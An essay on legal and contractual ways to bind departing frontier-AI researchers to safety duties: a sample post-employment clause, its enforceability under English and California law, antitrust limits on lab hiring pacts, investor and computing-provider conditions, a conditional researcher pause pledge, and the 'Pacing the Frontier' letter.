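> For three years after I leave the Lab, I will not help any organization train an AI model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, unless that organization has published a safety framework and an independent auditor has confirmed within the past year that it follows the framework. The Lab will pay me $100,000 at the end of each year in which I keep this promise. If I break it, I will repay what I have received.

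The computing threshold comes from California's SB 53. Unlike a non-compete, the clause lets the researcher join a careful competitor the next day, and it stops restricting them once their new employer passes an audit.

The clause suits founders better than employees, because a founder can decide to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For founders, the promise therefore amounts to a duty to build safely. An ordinary employee can't make that decision, so the clause only bars them from training large models at certain companies.

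That list could currently be very long. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If no auditor has confirmed that any company follows its framework, the researcher can't train a large model anywhere, and the clause becomes a three-year non-compete. A lab that wanted to use the clause fairly would have to wait until several employers had passed an audit.

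### Would a court enforce it?

A contract normally requires each side to give something. OpenAI's exit agreement was weak partly because it offered people only what they had already earned, whereas $100,000 a year would be more than they had earned. If 100 researchers left each year and all kept the promise, the lab would eventually be paying 300 people a total of $30 million a year, which a large lab can afford. The payments would help make the promise binding, but they would give researchers little reason to keep it, because they are small next to the $3.3 million that a rival offered in the invented example.

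The wording would cause more trouble. An engineer who writes training code clearly helps to train a model, but it is less clear whether someone who cleans data or negotiates for chips does. A specialist who tests the unfinished model for weapons knowledge might also be helping to train it, so the clause should exempt safety and security work. A company could also satisfy the clause by publishing a one-page framework that commits it to almost nothing and having an auditor confirm that it complies. The lab could list what a framework must contain, but the parties could then argue over every item.

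Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework and an audit, but finding out what one researcher does there or how much computing a training run has used is much harder. The lab could ask former staff to sign a statement each year that they have kept the promise, but their new employer's confidentiality agreement might forbid them to give details.

Even if the lab proved a breach, it would struggle to show a loss, because the danger from a rival's untested model falls mostly on the public. The clause therefore fixes the payment in advance. English courts enforce such a payment if it protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing. But a researcher who broke the sample promise in the third year would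 owe only $200,000, which a new employer could cover with a signing bonus.

An injunction (a court order) would be more useful to the lab. Judges don't force people to perform personal work, but they sometimes enforce a promise not to work elsewhere. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court forbade the singer Johanna Wagner to sing for a rival of the theater that had hired her, though it couldn't make her perform at that theater. A judge could similarly order a researcher to stop training a model, but wouldn't order them to test it for weapons risks. The order could last until the new employer passed an audit, which would give the employer a reason to get one.

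To win that order in London, the lab would have to show that the clause protected a legitimate interest. It would struggle to argue that the clause protected its secrets, since an audited rival could use them as well as an unaudited one. It would therefore have to rely on the untested argument about public safety. Three years is also far longer than English courts usually accept.

### Why California would probably void the clause

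California's Business and Professions Code section 16600 voids any contract "by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession" (Public.law). In the *Edwards* case, Arthur Andersen argued that "restrained" meant "prohibited", which would have allowed reasonable limits on a person's work, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that reading (Allen Matkins, 2008). The sample clause is the kind of limit Arthur Andersen was defending.

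Calling the restriction a safety clause wouldn't make it enforceable. In *Golden v. California Emergency Physicians* (2015), a doctor had settled a lawsuit on terms that could have kept him out of hospitals where his former employer worked. A federal appeals court held that section 16600 covers every contract that restrains someone's profession, not only non-competes, according to Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California*. The repayment term would probably fail too, because the statute also voids penalties for joining a competitor, according to CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited*.

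The statute protects only lawful work. If the law already required the new employer to have an audited framework, a researcher's promise not to help the employer break that law might be enforceable. But the promise would add little, because the state could act against the employer directly.

A California lab that tried this would also take a legal risk. A former employee who loses a job over an unenforceable non-compete may have a claim against the employer that used it, according to Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008), written after *Edwards*. Prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 for each void non-compete in a company's contracts, according to Vaquill (2026). If a court treated the sample clause as a non-compete and counted 1,000 contracts separately, the lab could owe up to $2.5 million.

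A weaker clause might be enforceable in California if it left people free to take any job. Researchers could promise never to falsify a safety test, and to ask their new employer in writing whether it will test a model before release. They could also promise to tell an independent trust where they work and whether the company has published a framework. None of this would stop a reckless project, but its managers couldn't later claim that nobody had asked about testing.

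### Who should enforce the promise?

The old lab would be a poor enforcer, because it would choose whom to sue for commercial reasons and could waive the promise for a fee, as it can with a non-compete. An independent trust wouldn't have these motives if it took no money from the labs whose former staff it watched. In England it would need its own agreement with each researcher, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce some contracts made for their benefit, but not the terms of an employment contract against an employee. The trust would also have a weaker case than the lab, because it has no secrets or customers to protect and would have to persuade a judge that public safety alone justifies limiting where someone works. In California, section 16600 voids such a restraint no matter who tries to enforce it.

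A public body could avoid these problems, since a legislature can create an exception to section 16600 or to the English rules. The body could also demand records from the new employer, and no researcher could pay it to waive the duty. But a government could use the same power against researchers who criticize it. A legislature willing to create such an exception could also simply require every company that trains large models to have an audited framework. A personal duty would then matter mostly for misconduct that a new employer might never hear about, such as faking test results.

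### Promises by the lab that hires

A researcher's new employer, unlike their old lab, can give them the right to refuse unsafe work in the new job. Every employment contract could let staff refuse to work on a model that has missed a promised test, and bar the company from firing them or cancelling their shares for refusing. This term restricts the company rather than the worker, so it isn't a restraint of trade. If every frontier lab adopted it, researchers would keep the same right when they moved from one lab to another.

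Any lab can adopt such a term on its own. Labs take a legal risk if they agree to hire only on these terms, and a larger one if they agree not to hire from companies that refuse to use them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

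In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google, Intel and three other technology companies stop promising not to recruit each other's staff. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees. A safety agreement would be easier to defend if it left pay alone and let people move freely among the labs that joined. But a promise not to hire from any other lab would look like a boycott. Section 16600 also applies when a contract between companies restrains workers who never signed it.

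Safety is a weak defense in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks the case may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. Another expert in the collection says industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In the early 1980s, for example, steel companies packed a fire safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of its code.

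On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on an essay by Dario Amodei and the replies that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day. Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, but a signed hiring pact plainly would, so a court would only have to decide whether the pact was reasonable.

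In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman didn't think the labs needed to wait for one. The companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill.

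Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Justice Department can provide it through a business review letter, which tells companies how the department views a plan before they carry it out. Labs could request one for a shared hiring term. They could also let an outside body draft the term, and each lab could decide on its own whether to use it. That would lower the antitrust risk, but no lab could be sure its rivals would adopt the term.

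### Conditions from investors and computing providers

A start-up's investors can impose a safety duty before it hires anyone. For the invented company with $2 billion, the first training run above California's threshold would cost about $139 million. If its investors released $100 million at the start and held back the rest until an auditor approved its safety framework, the founders couldn't afford to finish that run without that approval. If they released $200 million at the start, the founders could pay for the whole run without it.

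California law is more likely to allow such conditions than the sample clause. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should assess whether a restriction one business accepts from another is reasonable, rather than void it automatically. A start-up could therefore promise its investors something that its researchers couldn't validly promise their old lab.

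Well-known founders can choose among investors, though, and may prefer those who set no conditions. David Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, was worth $5.1 billion after its first funding round, according to Nolan. Investors competing to fund a company like that have little reason to be the only ones who insist on an audit. Those who do insist can waive the condition later if it delays a profitable product.

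Computing providers are fewer and harder to replace. They can see roughly how much computing a customer uses, so they could detect a large training run that an old employer would never hear about. A cloud contract could require the start-up to publish a framework before it uses more than a set amount of computing. But the largest providers build AI models themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Ineffable gets computing power from Google Cloud, which belongs to the same company as the lab Silver left. If Google enforced a safety condition against Ineffable, it would be policing a possible rival, as an old lab would if it enforced the sample clause.

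### The conditional pledge

Researchers could also make a promise to one another. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes a pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months, which would take effect only if at least *N* employees at each frontier lab sign. Those who signed could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research.

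The condition means that no one has to act alone. A researcher who leaves a lab on their own gives up a lot for little effect, but one who signs gives up nothing until enough people have signed to make a difference. A website would keep the names secret until then and publish a running total for each lab, without naming the lab. If *N* were 100 and three labs had totals of 27, 98 and 125, everyone could see that two had not yet reached the threshold.

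Because every lab has to reach *N*, the least willing one has a veto. The proposal lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had a 70% chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would do so is

$$0.7^7 \approx 8\%.$$

Leaving out the two Chinese labs raises the chance to about 17%. The labs' chances aren't really independent, since a rising total at one lab would encourage people at others. But a single lab with few worried staff could still block the whole pledge.

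The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open. A higher *N* would make the pause more effective but less likely to happen. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees in July 2026, so 100 signatures would be less than 2% of its staff. The pause could still hurt the lab if those 100 included most of the people who train its largest models, but the lab would lose little capability work if they were mostly safety researchers.

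The organizers would have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each signatory works at a frontier lab, and according to the proposal, no way of checking a work email address is free of risk. A leak could get signatories fired before the pause began. Some people also couldn't afford months without pay. Staff on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them, and the pledge would bar them from the capability work they were best qualified for. American labor law protects people who strike over their own working conditions, but its protection is much less certain for a strike over what a product might do to the public. Staff at Chinese labs could also face trouble from the government.

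One commenter doubted that the pause would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also estimated that the labs they trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to join. The proposal's author agreed that researchers might be losing their power to slow the field.

The proposal was inspired by biologists who gave up work on mirror life, cells built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and called for a halt to efforts to create them. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell themselves. This shows that scientists will sometimes abandon work they find exciting. But a mirror cell was probably at least a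 decade away, nobody was selling one, and a few funders could stop most of the research. AI researchers, by contrast, would be stopping work that already earns their employers billions of dollars.

The pledge also doesn't carry over to a new job. Signatories are counted by lab, so the proposal recommends that they revoke their signatures when they leave. A researcher who quits to found a start-up is then free to train models throughout the pause. The pledge could instead bind people wherever they work and still include them in the count for some months after they leave a lab. It would still be a moral promise that no court would enforce, though breaking it in public could damage a researcher's reputation.

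### "Pacing the Frontier" asks governments to act

Far more researchers have signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 28, 2026, which requires less of them. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. None of them promised to stop working, refuse a task or stay out of a careless lab.

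The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the total at 1,224 and cited an early count by company:

| Company | Signatories | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior people signed as well, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed. His company was not on METR's list of companies with published safety policies. By signing, he asked for a way to slow the whole field but took on no duty to write a policy for his own company.

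These numbers don't measure how many people would sign the conditional pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios, so signing it was unlikely to anger a manager. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). If almost a quarter were that cautious about a letter their employers supported, many would hesitate to promise a walkout.

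Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the letter for "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi partly agreed but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. Another advantage of the letter's modesty is that if governments did develop a way to slow every frontier lab, it would apply to researchers wherever they worked, including at labs founded by people who never signed anything.

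### Two researchers who leave to found labs

Suppose two researchers resign in early 2027, one from a lab in San Francisco and one from a lab in London. Both know how to train a frontier model, and each starts a company to do so in the city where they worked. The London researcher has a twelve-month non-compete, and Britain's planned reform of non-competes is not yet in force. Both researchers signed confidentiality agreements, and both companies have plenty of money but no revenue.

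| Instrument | San Francisco founder | London founder | Does it require safe conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lab's safety commitment | Forbids nothing after they leave | Same | No |
| Non-compete | Void | May forbid founding a competitor for up to twelve months | No |
| Garden leave | Rarely usable | Forbids other work until the notice period ends, if the contract allows it | No |
| Trade secret law | Forbids using or disclosing the old lab's secrets until they become public | Similar | No, and it may block reuse of a secret safety test |
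| Confidentiality agreement | Forbids disclosing other private information, often with no end date | Same | No |
| Nondisparagement term, if they signed one | Forbids criticizing the old lab, often for life | Same | No |
| Equity terms | Cost them their unvested shares, but can't punish them for competing | Cost them their unvested shares, and perhaps earned ones if they compete | No |
| Whistleblower law | Protects some reports about the old lab, less clearly once they have left | Protects more reports, including some made after leaving | No |
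| Sample clause | Probably void | Uncertain, and three years is probably too long | Yes, a published and audited framework before a large training run |
| Investor or computing condition | Lasts as long as the contract | Same | Yes, if the contract includes it |
| Conditional pledge | Ends when they leave the old lab | Same | No, only a temporary halt |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Forbids nothing | Same | No |

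The San Francisco founder can rent chips the day after resigning. The London founder may have to wait until early 2028, when the best models will score about 14 points higher on Epoch AI's index if progress continues at its recent pace. The London company might lose investors or its first employees because of the wait, but the wait wouldn't make it test its model once work began.

Britain's reform could shorten that wait. The government is also considering whether to apply the new limits to shareholder agreements and equity awards, according to White & Case's *UK government launches consultation on options for reform of non-compete clauses*. If it does, a London lab couldn't avoid the limits by moving the restriction from the employment contract into a share award. Depending on the wording, the reform could also void the sample clause, unless Parliament made an exception for safety.

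For both founders, laws that apply to their companies may matter more than anything they signed at their old labs. If either offers a sufficiently capable model in the European Union, the AI Act will require safety testing, while SB 53's duty to follow a framework won't begin until the company has substantial revenue. Until then, the only binding safety duties in the table that are likely to be enforceable in both cities are those their investors or computing providers require. The founders could also write their own framework on the first day without breaching their old agreements, as long as they didn't copy a secret test.
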